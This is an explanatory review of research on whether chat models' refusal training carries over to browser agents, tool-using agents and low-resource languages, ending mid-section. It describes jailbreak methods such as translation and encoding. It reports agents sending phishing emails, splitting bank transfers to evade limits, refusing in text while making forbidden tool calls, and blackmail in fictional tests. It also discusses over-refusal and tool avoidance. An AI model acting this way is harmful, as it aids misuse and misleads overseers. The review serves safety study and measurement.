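# How well chat safety training carries over to agents, images and low-resource languages

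## How chat models learn to refuse, and why refusal may not carry over

Companies that release large language models train them to decline requests for help with fraud, violence, hacking and other harms. Most of that training takes place in English text chat. The same models now also read images, listen to speech, answer in languages that are rare in their training data, and operate software for their users. Researchers can test whether the models still refuse in those settings. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for an email that persuades someone to share their social security number. A model with refusal training turns the request down or writes something harmless in a chat window, but the same model writes and sends the email when it has a web browser and the recipient's address. In the paper's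 tests, seven of the eight models that controlled a browser attempted phishing content of some kind.

An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, a browser or a computer screen instead of only writing replies. A surface is one way of using a model, such as chat, browser control, image input or a particular language. Refusal carries over when the model still refuses on a surface where developers did not train it to refuse.

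### Where refusal comes from

A developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model that has learned languages, programming, file formats and a good deal of harmful information. A base model continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to act as an assistant or refuse requests.

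The usual recipe for the next part goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned its base model, GPT-3, on example replies to prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People then compared alternative replies, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which ones they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards replies that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers have since varied the recipe. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model compares the replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human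 Feedback* (2025) explains that the format of the example replies also matters for the later stages, which build on it.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It is seldom a separate stage and usually makes up a share of the data in the stages above. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes one such mix for a research model, with 10,000 records split evenly between safety prompts and general ones. The safety prompts come from two public collections, WildJailbreak and PKU-SafeRLHF, and the general half comes from four sets of ordinary instructions, conversations and school mathematics. All six collections consist of text. The model that writes the example replies for the safety half is instructed to refuse clearly and suggest a legitimate alternative. The general half helps prevent unnecessary refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) notes that, without ordinary instructions,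 short task requests in its own data would appear almost only alongside refusals, and a model could learn to refuse requests simply because they are short.

Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of material. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sampled eight replies from a small Qwen model to each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak's training set and built its safety training from the results.

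The Allen Institute for AI has released the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 model, so researchers can compare them to see which training stage contributes most to refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested each version on two public sets of harmful prompts and used another model to label the replies as safe or unsafe.

| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, by stage | Unsafe replies, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe replies, AILuminate |
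|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all of the fall comes from fine-tuning on example replies. The smaller changes on SORRY-Bench deserve less weight, because two runs of the fine-tuned version with the same settings scored 3.0% and 3.9%. The later rise on AILuminate is too large to be explained by variation between runs. The base model's score is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a base model that wanders off the subject counts as safe even though it hasn't refused anything. Second, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes mixing instruction data and worked reasoning into the middle phase of training, so Olmo 3's base model had already seen instructions before fine-tuning began.

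Reinforcement learning does not produce refusal by itself. Five other Olmo 3 versions were trained with it directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction-following, general chat or a mixture. Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench from 10.3% to 55.7% for these versions, and the highest rate exceeded the base model's. The versions differ in both data and objective, so the spread can't be attributed to either alone.

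### Why a learned refusal may stay where it was learned

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on examples drawn from some distribution of inputs. It does not directly constrain how the network behaves on inputs that are very rare in that distribution. Many rules can fit the same examples. One network might learn to decline any harmful request, while another might learn to decline only harmful requests written as short English questions. If every harmful training example is a short English question, both networks get the same training score, so a developer cannot use that score to determine which rule a network has learned.

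A move from D to another distribution of inputs is called a distribution shift, and it is a general problem in machine learning. Kumar and colleagues treat the move from chat to browser as one such shift and suggest two reasons why refusal weakens there. First, refusal examples tend to be short, whereas an agent's input includes the current web page and a record of its earlier actions. Second, refusal data may lack many harms specific to browsing, such as repeated attempts to get into someone else's account, because developers can't easily foresee every use of an agent before release.

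Refusal may still carry over, because the same weights handle every setting and a model may represent a request's harmfulness in much the same way however the request arrives. Research that Latif and colleagues review links refusal to a direction in the model's internal activations, called the refusal direction. Some of the refusal learned in chat training should carry over to any setting that triggers the same activations.

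### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Most discussion of where refusal fails starts from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two failure modes of safety training. This account is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one and adds that the reasons safeguards fail remain insufficiently understood.

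Competing objectives arise because a chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would conflict with one of the first two aims. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). With one such wording, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% for a control with almost the same wording but no conflict, and 3% for the requests alone. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve this, because the conflict lies in the training objective.

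Mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that no refusal example covers. When a harmful request relies on one of those abilities, the model understands it and complies instead of refusing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as overfitting: safety training uses relatively little data, and the model learns the patterns in that data better than the principle behind them.

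The clearest evidence in *Jailbroken* comes from 32 harmful requests written in an encoded form of text, which a model may encounter on the web but which people do not normally use in conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, giving unclear replies to 91% and harmful replies to 3%. GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful replies to 34%, or about 11, compared with one when the requests were in plain English. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 gave harmful replies to 38% of the encoded requests and none of the plain ones. In a milder variant of the test, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to only 9%, or about three requests, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the details of the test. The results for Claude v1.3 also show that fixing one weakness can leave others. It refused every role-play attack in the set, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play,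 but for each of the 32 requests some other attack succeeded.

Wei and colleagues describe this as indirect confirmation. They could not inspect either company's safety data, so they inferred that it was unlikely to contain encoded requests because such requests are unusual. The inference is plausible, but it invites circular reasoning, since anyone who cannot see the training data can attribute any failure to an input missing from it. The hypothesis is informative only when we know independently what the data contained.

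### What the hypothesis predicts, and what would count against it

If mismatched generalization is right, harmful compliance should be most common where a model is capable but has had little safety training. An agent whose refusal examples all came from chat would carry out some requests that it would refuse in chat, if it can use a browser. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, would comply more often when part of a harmful request is in an image that it can read.

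In a low-resource language, one with little text in the training data, such as Zulu or Yoruba, the rate of harmful responses should rise and then fall as models become more capable. A weak model misunderstands the harmful request and produces nothing of use, while a stronger one understands it and complies. The rate should fall only once safety data in that language, or better transfer from English, catches up. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 show the initial rise for encoded text. Wei and colleagues concluded that greater scale can open new gaps, because safety training must also cover every new ability.

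The hypothesis would be weaker if the gap stayed just as wide on a surface with plentiful safety data. Competing objectives would then explain the failure better, since an agent is instructed to finish the task no matter how many refusals it was trained on. The hypothesis would also be weaker if refusal spread freely from chat-only training to surfaces absent from the data, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained open-weight models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the data. (A tool call is a structured output that makes software act, for example by querying a database or sending an email.) Afterwards, three of the models called a tool less often in response to a harmful request. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 54.8 for Hermes-3, but by only 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure comes from a single training run,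 and other runs were inconclusive.

Anthropic's experience suggests that chat safety training sometimes carries over to agents and sometimes does not. Nearly all the harmlessness training for its Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) largely blames the lack of tool use in that training for misconduct such as blackmail in fictional tests where the model acted as an agent. The paper hypothesises that where safety training is thin, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about how an AI behaves. This is in effect mismatched generalization. Yet training on a small set of chat transcripts, in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas, reduced the misconduct to about zero, even though the tests required tool use and the transcripts contained none. The tests concerned the model's own conduct, not harmful requests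 from users, so they bear on refusal only by analogy.

These results fit a loose version of the hypothesis, in which some refusal carries over to agents but the amount is hard to predict from chat alone. They do not fit the strict version, in which chat data does nothing for agents. Similarly, *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls.

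### How researchers measure carry-over

The basic instrument is the matched request: one harmful request posed on two surfaces, with its intent held as constant as possible. The test suite of Kumar and colleagues, for example, pairs each of 100 browser tasks with a chat request. (Their paper later appeared at the ICLR conference under the title *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*.)

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model carries out or attempts. A judge marks each outcome as harmful or not. The name is slightly misleading, because researchers also use it for plain requests with no added attack. The carry-over gap is the ASR on the new surface minus the ASR in chat. If the requests are matched across the two surfaces, researchers can also compare them pair by pair, for example with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose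 outcomes differ. Latif and colleagues used this test to compare settings of the same model.

Results depend heavily on how replies are judged. Wei and colleagues labelled more than 5,000 replies by hand because many were encoded or garbled, and they kept a separate label for unclear ones. Hand-labelling is slow, so most later work uses software. The simplest kind searches for stock phrases of refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checks such a detector against WildGuard, a trained classifier that looks at the meaning of a reply. A phrase search is risky for agents because some apologise, decline and then carry on with the task, as Kumar and colleagues found. They used GPT-4o as their judge. Manual checks found errors in both directions, but the team did not think these were enough to change the main result.

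The choice of judge can greatly change a model's measured safety. Latif and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 3.4% unsafe on SORRY-Bench under their general judge and 17.0% under the benchmark's own. The ranking of models changed too. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, looked less safe than three commercial systems under the general judge and safer than all of them under the benchmark's. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's SORRY-Bench results were empty replies or blocks by the provider, which the scoring counted as safe, so part of its low score came from outside the model. An attack success rate (ASR) is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the judge, and the two sides of a matched comparison should at least share one. Using a judge that also guided training adds another risk, since a model can learn to satisfy the metric. For that reason, *Qwen3Guard* scored with two other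 classifiers instead of its own.

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so good studies also report over-refusal, the rate at which a model declines harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) plots resistance to attacks against compliance on harmless prompts, including those from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that resemble harmful ones. Harmless prompts often get less attention. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, too few to detect a small rise in over-refusal.

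An agent can also look safe because it lacks the skill to carry out a harmful task, so Kumar and colleagues first gave each agent ten harmless tasks and dropped one agent framework that could not complete them. Translation can also make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.5's harmful rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 17.0% on the original prompts to an average of 9.8% on translated ones. But before judging the replies, Latif and colleagues used a small translation model to turn the first 3,000 characters of each one back into English, and some harmful content may have been lost in that step.

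Sometimes the two requests are not equivalent. Kumar and colleagues changed the chat requests as little as they could, but they had to add details to make them work in a browser. A request to outline a plan became a request to email or post it, and a blackmail note with no particular recipient was given an address. The browser version is arguably worse because somebody receives the result, so a model that takes this into account should refuse it more often. But the extra detail may also make the request look like routine office work, which would make refusal less likely. The judge also evaluates different material: a written reply in chat, but typed text or a running commentary on the agent's actions in the browser. Translation can soften a threat or lose an idiom. Any of these differences could produce small gaps between surfaces, but very large gaps are harder to explain this way.

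### Coverage gaps, erosion and regression

A genuine gap can arise in more than one way. A coverage gap is a failure on a surface where developers never adequately trained safe behaviour. Erosion is the loss of safe behaviour when a model is later trained for something else. A regression occurs when a newer model behaves worse than an older one on the same test and surface.

The third term, regression, describes a difference between models without specifying its cause. By this definition, GPT-4 regressed from GPT-3.5 Turbo on encoded requests, giving 11 harmful replies compared with one, although the older model had mostly failed to understand the requests and so had little safe behaviour to lose. Olmo 3's AILuminate figure rose from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% in the final version, which looks more like erosion. The figures can support that reading because Latif and colleagues tested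 one model on one surface before and after the later training, a comparison that outsiders can seldom make for commercial models.

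## The same harmful request in chat and to an agent

Much of the research on refusal in agents builds on BrowserART, a suite of 100 paired chat and browser requests from Kumar and colleagues. In 47 of the pairs, the harm lies in text that the agent writes and sends, such as a phishing email. In the other 53, it lies in what the agent does on a website, such as repeatedly clicking on an advertisement to defraud the advertiser or filling in an official form under a false identity. The team took 54 of the chat requests from two existing collections and wrote the rest, including 40 of the 53 about harmful actions on websites. They also built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the browser tasks so that the agents would not post anything in public. The other 23 tasks needed the real internet, and the team watched the agents during these and could step in.

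Eight models ran inside OpenHands, an open-source program that shows the model a text outline of the current web page, carries out the action it chooses and then shows it the new page. The table gives the ASR for plain requests. In the middle column, the chat request came after the code of a long Wikipedia page.

| Model | Chat | Chat, after a long web page | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 8% | 74% |
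| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 7% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| o1-mini | 5% | 1% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2% | 1% | 10% |

Every model refused fewer harmful requests in the browser than in chat, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was 62 requests out of 100 for GPT-4o, far more than judging errors could plausibly explain, but only eight for Llama 3.1, where a few misjudged replies could change the result considerably. Six of the eight agents attempted a quarter of the tasks or fewer, so most of the refusal these models showed in chat carried over to the browser.

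The two o1 models, both Claude models and Llama 3.1 still refused most requests to write harmful content, and most of their failures were harmful interactions. The steps of such an interaction are usually harmless individually and do damage only in combination. An agent that writes a threatening email is doing nearly the same thing as a chat model that writes one, so refusal examples from chat should help it. They should help much less when an agent is clicking on an advertisement repeatedly. Mismatched generalization predicts roughly this pattern.

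Attacks developed for chat worked on the agents too. Manually rewriting the requests that an agent had refused raised o1-preview's attack success rate from 13% to 63% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 98%. All of these figures are now dated, since the models are from 2024. BrowserART scores for models released in 2026 are hard to find.

### Which part of an agent weakens refusal

Kumar and colleagues suspected that long inputs partly caused the gap, so they tested the effect of adding a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), shown in the middle column of the table. Only Gemini's rate rose, from 5% to 8%, so length alone does not explain the gap. But this control leaves a lot open, because a Wikipedia page contains no actions for the model to take and no record of actions it has already taken.

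In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o as a plain chat model and added the components of the OpenHands agent step by step. They used ten requests from BrowserART and ran each one three times. One component is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. OpenHands copies the user's request into it.

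| Set-up | Clear refusals, out of 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Chat | 30 |
| Request also placed in the system prompt | 28 |
| The same, with a list of actions to choose from one at a time | 22 |
| Full agent, which also sees the page and its own earlier actions | 16 |
| Full agent, with the request left in the user's own words | 20 |
| Full agent on real websites instead of imitations | 3 |

A list of actions made a difference only when the request was in the system prompt as well as the user's message. In that case, a model that planned all its steps in advance refused slightly more often (25 runs) than one that chose them one at a time. Chiang and colleagues suggest that an agent working step by step loses track of what the steps are for.

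The row about the user's own words matters because OpenHands normally has a model paraphrase the request before the agent starts work, and the paraphrase can remove the harm. In one example, a request for a phishing email became an instruction to visit the email site and summarise what it offered, which no model should refuse. Some of the lost refusals are therefore failures of the software around the model, which better refusal training would not fix.

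These numbers are small, and a difference of two or three runs may come from a single request, so the order of the components is uncertain. The overall fall from 30 clear refusals to 16 is harder to dismiss. The paper's appendix also shows a jailbreak prefix before the request, which suggests that the rates are for jailbreak attempts rather than plain requests, making them a poor comparison with the BrowserART table.

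A later result also suggests that the software around a model affects whether it attempts harmful tasks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that agent frameworks attempted about 95% or more of the tasks, regardless of how well aligned the underlying model was. Claude models that controlled the computer directly attempted substantially fewer. But the test design partly accounts for the high rates, because the tasks begin with harmless-looking instructions and a task counted as attempted if the agent proceeded in at least one of three runs.

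### Tool calls without a browser

Many agents work entirely through tool calls and never see a web page. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks for such agents, covering 11 kinds of harm and expanded to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. The tools are imitations that send no real emails and move no real money. Each task requires two to eight tools, often in a particular order. A checklist written for each task gives partial credit for completed steps, and a separate judge decides whether the agent refused. Each task also has a harmless version, which measures how well the model can do that kind of work.

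Without any attack, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and earned 82.2% of the available credit. GPT-4o mini refused 22.0%, GPT-4o 48.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 78.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%. When GPT-4o did not refuse, it scored 90.1% on the harmful tasks, about the same as its 89.9% on the harmless versions. The small Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.9% of the harmful tasks and scored only 3.1%, but it scored only 42.7% on the harmless versions, so some of its apparent safety came from limited ability.

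A model that complies with harmful requests as an agent might also comply with them in chat, so high compliance alone does not show a carry-over gap. To compare the two, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote similar requests that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these and 50.0% of the agent tasks. Three Claude models each refused about seven percentage points more in chat than as agents; Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% in chat and 88.6% as an agent. The paper says this comparison covers 76 tasks, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/44, so the sample may be smaller. If it is 44, the gap for each Claude model is three tasks.

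GPT-4o's gap between chat and agent was 23 points in AgentHarm and 62 in BrowserART. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AgentHarm's counts refusals and BrowserART's counts harmful output. GPT-4o also refused fewer of AgentHarm's requests in chat, so its refusal rate had less room to fall. Still, the difference is too large to treat all agents alike. The gap can also reverse. Under a jailbreak template, Claude 3 Haiku refused 90.9% of the agent tasks but only 72.7% of the chat requests.

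xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm without any attack, and 0% on the company's own set of harmful chat requests. xAI (2025) reported a similar pattern for the previous version, Grok 4.1, which refused almost all harmful requests in chat but only "most" of those in AgentHarm. The two sets contain different requests, so the gap may exist because the chat requests are easier to refuse.

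Another measurement in the same system card supports this doubt. xAI ran an automated audit of how often its models cooperate with misuse in chat and as agents. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 14% of chat scenarios and 18% of agent scenarios. The rates were 33% and 24% for Grok 4.1, and 19% and 16% for Grok 4, so the two older models did worse in chat. xAI does not describe these scenarios as matched either, but none of the gaps is close to 30 points.

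### Refusing in words while acting

An agent produces both text and actions, and the two can conflict, as when an agent apologises and then carries on. In one run that Kumar and colleagues print, o1-preview had to get past a security question on somebody else's account. It declined to answer the question, then clicked on it to see whether an easier one was available. Kumar and colleagues speculate that refusal training may have rewarded the wording of a refusal regardless of what the model did next.

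Chiang and colleagues saw this in seven of their 30 runs on real websites and in none on imitation ones. It mostly happened after a setback such as a failed login, when the agent looked for another way forward and dropped its earlier refusal. The refusal can also come after the harmful action, as in a case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) where an agent under attack posted a spam review and then wrote in its final message that it could not help with spam.

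Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, defined a metric for the disagreement. They had six models act as workplace assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five mock tools that gave access to sensitive records containing planted personal data. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, five of them with a jailbreak framing, and two legitimate ones. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them on harmful scenarios.

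A run is text-safe if the model's final reply contains a refusal and none of the planted data. It is tool-call-safe if the model never attempted a forbidden call. The GAP metric is the share of runs that are text-safe but not tool-call-safe. A GAP of zero doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses in its final reply also scores zero.

The table shows the GAP and the ASR, which here is the share of harmful runs with at least one forbidden call. The runs used three system prompts, all of which told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The neutral prompt added nothing else, the safety prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, and the tool-encouraging prompt told it to call tools first and often.

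| Model | ASR, neutral | ASR, safety | ASR, tool-encouraging | GAP, neutral | GAP, safety | GAP, tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

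Under the safety prompt, 219 runs (about one in twenty) still combined a refusal with a forbidden call, and every model had some such runs. Nearly half of them (108) came from the legal scenarios. GPT-5.2 was the extreme case. With the tool-encouraging prompt, it refused in 266 final replies, but in 211 of those runs it had already attempted a forbidden call. Someone who monitors an agent only by reading its messages could mistake such runs for safe refusals.

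It is less clear that these models' replies contradict their actions. The scoring uses the reply that comes after all the tool calls, so a model that opens a file, finds that it is confidential and declines to pass it on counts towards the GAP. By definition, no planted data reached the user in these runs. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but answer that the query is itself a violation, because the request has already reached the database. That is a fair point about privacy, but it makes many of the 219 cases look like late refusals. In 167 of them, the model made one forbidden call and stopped.

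Plain compliance was the larger problem. GPT-5.2 attempted forbidden calls in 69% of neutral runs. This includes its GAP of 21% and another 46% of runs in which it showed the personal data to the user. GLM-4.7 had a GAP of only 7% but exposed data in 57% of runs.

The reasoning that some models write before acting may help explain how this happens. A rough keyword sort of Claude's 254 failures found that in 222 the model had recognised the risk in its reasoning before going ahead. In one of the paper's examples, the model identifies the jailbreak, resolves not to comply, and then concludes that the tools' own access controls can decide whether the user has permission. The authors propose that text and tool calls come from partly separate decision processes and that safety training mainly reaches the one for text, but their data cannot test what happens inside a model. They also had no chat-only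 condition, so the paper shows refusals and actions diverging within a run but, unlike *Behavior Beyond Text*, does not show how often the same models would have refused in chat.

### What the system prompt changes

Changing the system prompt shifted the attack success rate by 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 57 for GPT-5.2, with the other four models in between. For five of the six models, the safety prompt gave the lowest rate and the tool-encouraging prompt the highest. DeepSeek V3.2 was the exception. For reasons nobody has explained, it made fewer tool calls when the prompt encouraged them, averaging 1.8 per run instead of 3.4, and so made fewer forbidden calls.

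In a similar experiment in AgentHarm, adding a short instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6% and Mistral Large 2's from 1.1% to 32.7%. xAI (2025) also found that Grok 4 complied with fewer AgentHarm tasks when its system prompt included the company's refusal policy.

A few sentences of instructions can cut GPT-5.2's forbidden calls from 69% to 27%, so the model can already recognise many of these requests as ones to decline, and it does so when the instructions give that enough weight. Competing objectives explain this better than a failure of safety training to reach tool calls. AgentHarm's standard system prompt requires the agent to call all the necessary tools and not to ask the user questions. Harmful requests in chat usually come without such instructions, which may therefore account for part of the measured gap between chat and agents.

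Enforcement influenced the models' behaviour less than instructions did. In runs where software blocked the forbidden calls, less personal data reached the user (6 to 31 points less under the neutral prompt), but the models attempted those calls about as often as they did without blocking. The experiment could not have detected a change smaller than roughly 10 points.

The meaning of Claude's low ASR is also disputed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called no tool in 74% of its neutral runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Cartagena and Teixeira interpret this as tool avoidance rather than better judgement. For every model, including Claude, between 76% and 89% of the runs with at least one call contained a forbidden one. But an agent that refuses a request has no reason to call a tool, so this calculation excludes most of the refusals and keeps the failures. Measuring over-refusal would show which explanation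 is right, but the study does not do this. Its legitimate scenarios check whether ordinary work triggers a forbidden call, so an agent that never called a tool would pass them.

### Identical prompts with and without tools

Keeping the prompt fixed and only adding or removing tools avoids most differences in wording. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) used this method to test two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger sums to get round the limit. Across 1,500 runs, the models received the same requests in one of three setups: text only, with a transfer tool that let violations through, or with a transfer tool that blocked them.

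With tools, Llama broke the rules in 63% of ordinary requests and Mistral in 0%. The rates were 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, 82% and 57% when it required some arithmetic, 44% and 26% when it invoked authority, and 12% and 18% when it described an emergency. In the paper's illustration, the text-only model refuses to move $2,000 because of the limit, but sends $1,000 twice when given the tool.

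Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly with the rules in the text-only condition, but their results section shows this only for Llama. Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of the arithmetic requests, 18% of the emergencies and 2% of the appeals to authority. Its rate for emergencies was the same with tools.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the rate in the text-only condition is 0% by construction. It is more informative to compare what a model says it should do with what it then does. That difference is still large for Llama, but it would be more convincing if the text-only model had been asked to write out the exact transfers it would make.

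The paper also reports that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic scenarios but completed only 41%, and concludes that guardrails hide much of the risk. But 41% is exactly half of 82%, and the tool blocked violations in half of those scenarios, so the drop may come from how the runs were counted.

These requests were not malicious either. The user wanted a payment made, and the harm was in breaking a limit set by the bank. Refusal training mainly concerns people with bad intentions, so the study is better evidence about whether agents follow rules than about whether refusal carries over. It does show how readily a model that can state a rule will break it once it is able to.

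### Could the tests create the gap?

Part of the gap may come from the detail that Kumar and colleagues had to add to the chat requests. But the component study gave the chat model and the agent identical requests, and GPT-4o still went from 30 clear refusals to 16. A gap can therefore appear without rewording, at least in one model with ten requests. We don't know how much of BrowserART's 62-point gap the added detail explains.

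A prompt that names a tool may also push the model into using it. *Mind the GAP* tested this by writing each task twice, once naming the tool and once describing only the goal. Five of the six models behaved much the same either way. GPT-5.2 was about 10 points less safe when the prompt named the tool, although its forbidden calls became more common in finance and less common in employment. Naming the tool explains little of the overall result.

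Imitation tools are harder to assess. Chiang and colleagues' agent gave far fewer clear refusals on real websites than on imitations, although they had expected that a model that recognised a fake site might reasonably conclude that nobody would get hurt. The agent also completed the harmful task in only one run out of 30 on real sites, compared with ten on the imitations, because real pages were harder to use. Imitations may therefore make agents look both more willing to refuse and more capable of harm than they are, which makes the risk hard to summarise in a single figure. The tools in *Mind the GAP* have a different flaw, in that they return every record to anyone who asks. A real company's database would usually check permissions, so it is sometimes reasonable for a model to leave the decision to the access controls.

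Context matters most for the same study, because in four of its six fields any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden. An assistant at an investment firm has to open client accounts to do its job, and the call is wrong only if the user means to misuse the result. In the legitimate scenarios, models made a forbidden call in 3.8% of runs overall, and DeepSeek did so in 14.2%, so its ASR should be adjusted down the most. Context matters little for BrowserART and AgentHarm, where most tasks are openly malicious.

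Judging errors are smaller. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, three models from different companies scored the same agent replies, and all three agreed on 87.2% of them. Their differences largely cancelled out, as the overall harm rate was 78% by GPT-4o's scores and 79% by Gemini's. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human experts in 97.6% of 250 cases. Errors that large could explain the seven- or eight-point gaps for the Claude models and Llama 3.1, but not GPT-4o's gap in BrowserART.

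The age of the evidence is a bigger concern than any of these, since even the six models in *Mind the GAP* have successors. *SEAM* (2026) tested current agents on computer tasks whose harm becomes apparent only when the agent connects what it has read on different screens. Claude Opus 5.5, on its low-effort setting, took the harmful action in none of the risky runs and left 0.4% of them unfinished. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took it in 3.6% on low effort and 0.2% on high effort, but on high effort it ran out of steps in 94.7% of runs, so the 0.2% is weak evidence about its judgement. Other models in the study did much worse. On the medical tasks, ten configurations took the harmful action in 20% to 95% of cases.

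## The same harmful request in English and in other languages

Translating a harmful chat request usually changes it less than turning it into a browser task does. The user wants the same thing and the model still replies in chat, so in principle only the language changes. Two studies from October 2023 found that this change alone could make models less likely to refuse.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, into twelve other languages. They sent each instruction to GPT-4 with no added attack, translated the reply back into English and labelled it by hand. The table shows English and seven of the twelve languages.

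| Language | Harmful reply | Refusal | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The 79% success rate in the abstract, which later papers repeat, combines results from four languages. An instruction counts as a success if it worked in any of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, and no single language reached 79%. The attacker therefore had four attempts at each instruction, while the English baseline had one. Comparing Zulu alone with English is fairer, and the gap is still very large, at 53% against 1%.

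Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built a test set called MultiJail from 315 English prompts and native speakers' translations of them into nine other languages. Of the English prompts, 300 came from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Deng and colleagues grouped the other languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for pretraining. High-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) each make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource ones (Arabic, Korean and Thai) between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies to 0.6% of the prompts in English and to an average of 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource ones and 14.9% in low-resource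 ones. GPT-4's rates, in the same order, were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%.

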